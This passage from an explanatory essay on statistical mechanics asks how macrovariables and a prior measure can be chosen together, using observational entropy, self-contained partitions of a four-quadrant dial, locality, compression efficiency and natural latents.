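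Bai, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Macroscopic states and operations*, call a state macroscopic if an observer can recover it in this way from the measurement results. The four probabilities above are macroscopic relative to the four-to-one prior but not relative to the uniform one, so you need both a partition and a prior to determine which states are macroscopic.

*Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles* (2025) suggests using Jaynes's maximum-entropy distribution, for whatever constraints the observer knows, as the prior. This suits an observer who wants a consistent way to reason. But somebody still has to choose which quantities to constrain, as in the example of prime speeds, so the suggestion doesn't remove the circularity.

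Bai and colleagues also find that if an isolated system starts in a state that is macroscopic relative to the uniform prior, its observational entropy rises unless the later state is also macroscopic. The full distribution of a gas whose observational entropy has risen is therefore no longer macroscopic, even if the gas's pressure and temperature behave exactly as thermodynamics predicts. The macrovariables only need to predict their own future values, so requiring them to capture the whole distribution at every moment would be too strict.

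### A joint condition

These proposals suggest that neither the macrovariables nor the probabilities have to come first. One could look for a partition and a measure $\mu$ that fit each other and the dynamics. The dynamics should favour $\mu$. At a minimum they should preserve it, and in a mixing system they also bring the coarse predictions of other smooth densities into line with it, apart from disagreements about conserved quantities. And the partition should be self-contained under $\mu$, which means that if $G_t$ is the cell at time $t$,

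$$\mu(G_{t+1}\,|\,G_t, G_{t-1},\dots) = \mu(G_{t+1}\,|\,G_t).$$

This circularity is harmless, as it is when you solve two equations for two unknowns. But such equations can have many solutions, and here they always have at least two. One is the partition that puts every microstate in a single cell, so the system is certain to be in that cell at the next step. Another gives each microstate its own cell, so the present cell determines the next one. Both partitions are self-contained under any measure.

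There can be others in between. The dial's dynamics preserve only the uniform measure, so they fully determine the probabilities. Four quadrants can be grouped into cells in 15 ways, three of which are self-contained. The table compares these three with the two halves.

| Cells | Self-contained? | Bits needed to specify the cell | Bits the cell gives about the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four quadrants together | Yes | 0 | 0 |
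| Even and odd quadrants | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Right and left halves | No | 1 | 0 |
| Four separate quadrants | Yes | 2 | 2 |

So the condition rules out the halves, which are the obvious choice for anyone looking at the dial, but allows the alternating even and odd quadrants. Even with the right measure, it doesn't determine which of the remaining three to use.

It may not determine the measure either. On the moving string of bits, reading one bit at a time is self-contained under both stationary measures compared earlier, the fair-coin measure and the one that favours strings with 90% ones.

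### What would narrow the choice?

Physical interactions are local, and one could require the macrovariables to be local as well. If the partition can change from moment to moment, the initial position of one molecule satisfies the joint condition, but to recover it later you would need the position and momentum of every molecule in the box. The energy, by contrast, is very nearly a sum of contributions from small regions, each of which you could measure separately.

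Locality also helps to explain why energy is so durable. Energy can leave a region only through its surface, so a large region loses it slowly. The time heat takes to spread through still air grows with the square of the distance, so temperature differences even out in about half a second across 1 cm but take nearly a minute across 10 cm. Over times much shorter than the one for its size, a region's temperature depends very little on the temperatures around it.

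Shalizi and Moore admit that they can't explain why so many good macrovariables are totals of this kind, though they suggest that totals over nearly independent parts behave very regularly in large systems. They also can't explain why temperature works for almost every material. A theory that assumed locality might explain why totals are so common, but it would have to take the division of the world into regions of space as given. On the dial, a similar preference for cells without gaps would do harm, because it would reject the even and odd quadrants and leave only the two extremes.

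A second possibility is to prefer partitions that compress. Shalizi and Moore measure efficiency as the fraction of the information in the present state that helps predict the future. For a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help predict its value a millisecond later, so the efficiency is 0.87. Specifying the microstate takes about $6.6\times10^{20}$ bits, and only half of them help predict the microstate a nanosecond later.

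The microstates score only 0.5 here because chaos quickly reduces what a description of limited precision can predict. If you follow a deterministic, reversible system exactly, every bit of its microstate bears on its future and the efficiency is 1. That is higher than the energy's 0.87, so the comparison is not a strong argument for the energy. On the dial, grouping the quadrants into even and odd and keeping all four separate also both score 1. Minimizing the number of bits instead of taking a ratio would favor the single cell, which takes no bits. Compression has to trade the number of bits against what they help to predict, so someone has to decide what is worth predicting.

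Natural latents offer an answer to this, which is to look for the information that distant parts of the system share. A single cell fails mediation if the parts share anything, and the complete microstate fails redundancy, because you can't tell from one chunk of gas where the molecules in another chunk are. Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions therefore exclude both extremes, which requiring self-contained dynamics can't do. But they do so only if $\mu$ gives substantial weight to more than one temperature, and those weights can't come from the dynamics.

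The last candidate is robustness, which requires the partition to remain nearly self-contained if the measure changes a little. This would exclude variables that work only because of a precise coincidence in the initial conditions. If "a little" means multiplying the measure by a smooth factor, the requirement also agrees with the reasons for preferring the Liouville measure. But smoothness depends on the choice of coordinates, and the two extreme partitions also meet the requirement because they are self-contained under every measure. *Macroscopicity and observational deficit in states, operations, and correlations* (2025) covers the single-cell partition as a limiting case, in which the prior itself is the only macroscopic state.

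Real gases meet all these conditions only approximately, so someone has to set a tolerance and a timescale. Shalizi and Moore point out that a description in terms of local densities and one in terms of totals can both be correct, because they are used to answer different questions. For the earlier box of still air, local densities are needed for about a minute, and after that the totals are enough. If you measure the pressure and energy of a litre of gas at a fixed temperature once a year, no reading helps to predict the next, so the best partition at that timescale has a single cell.
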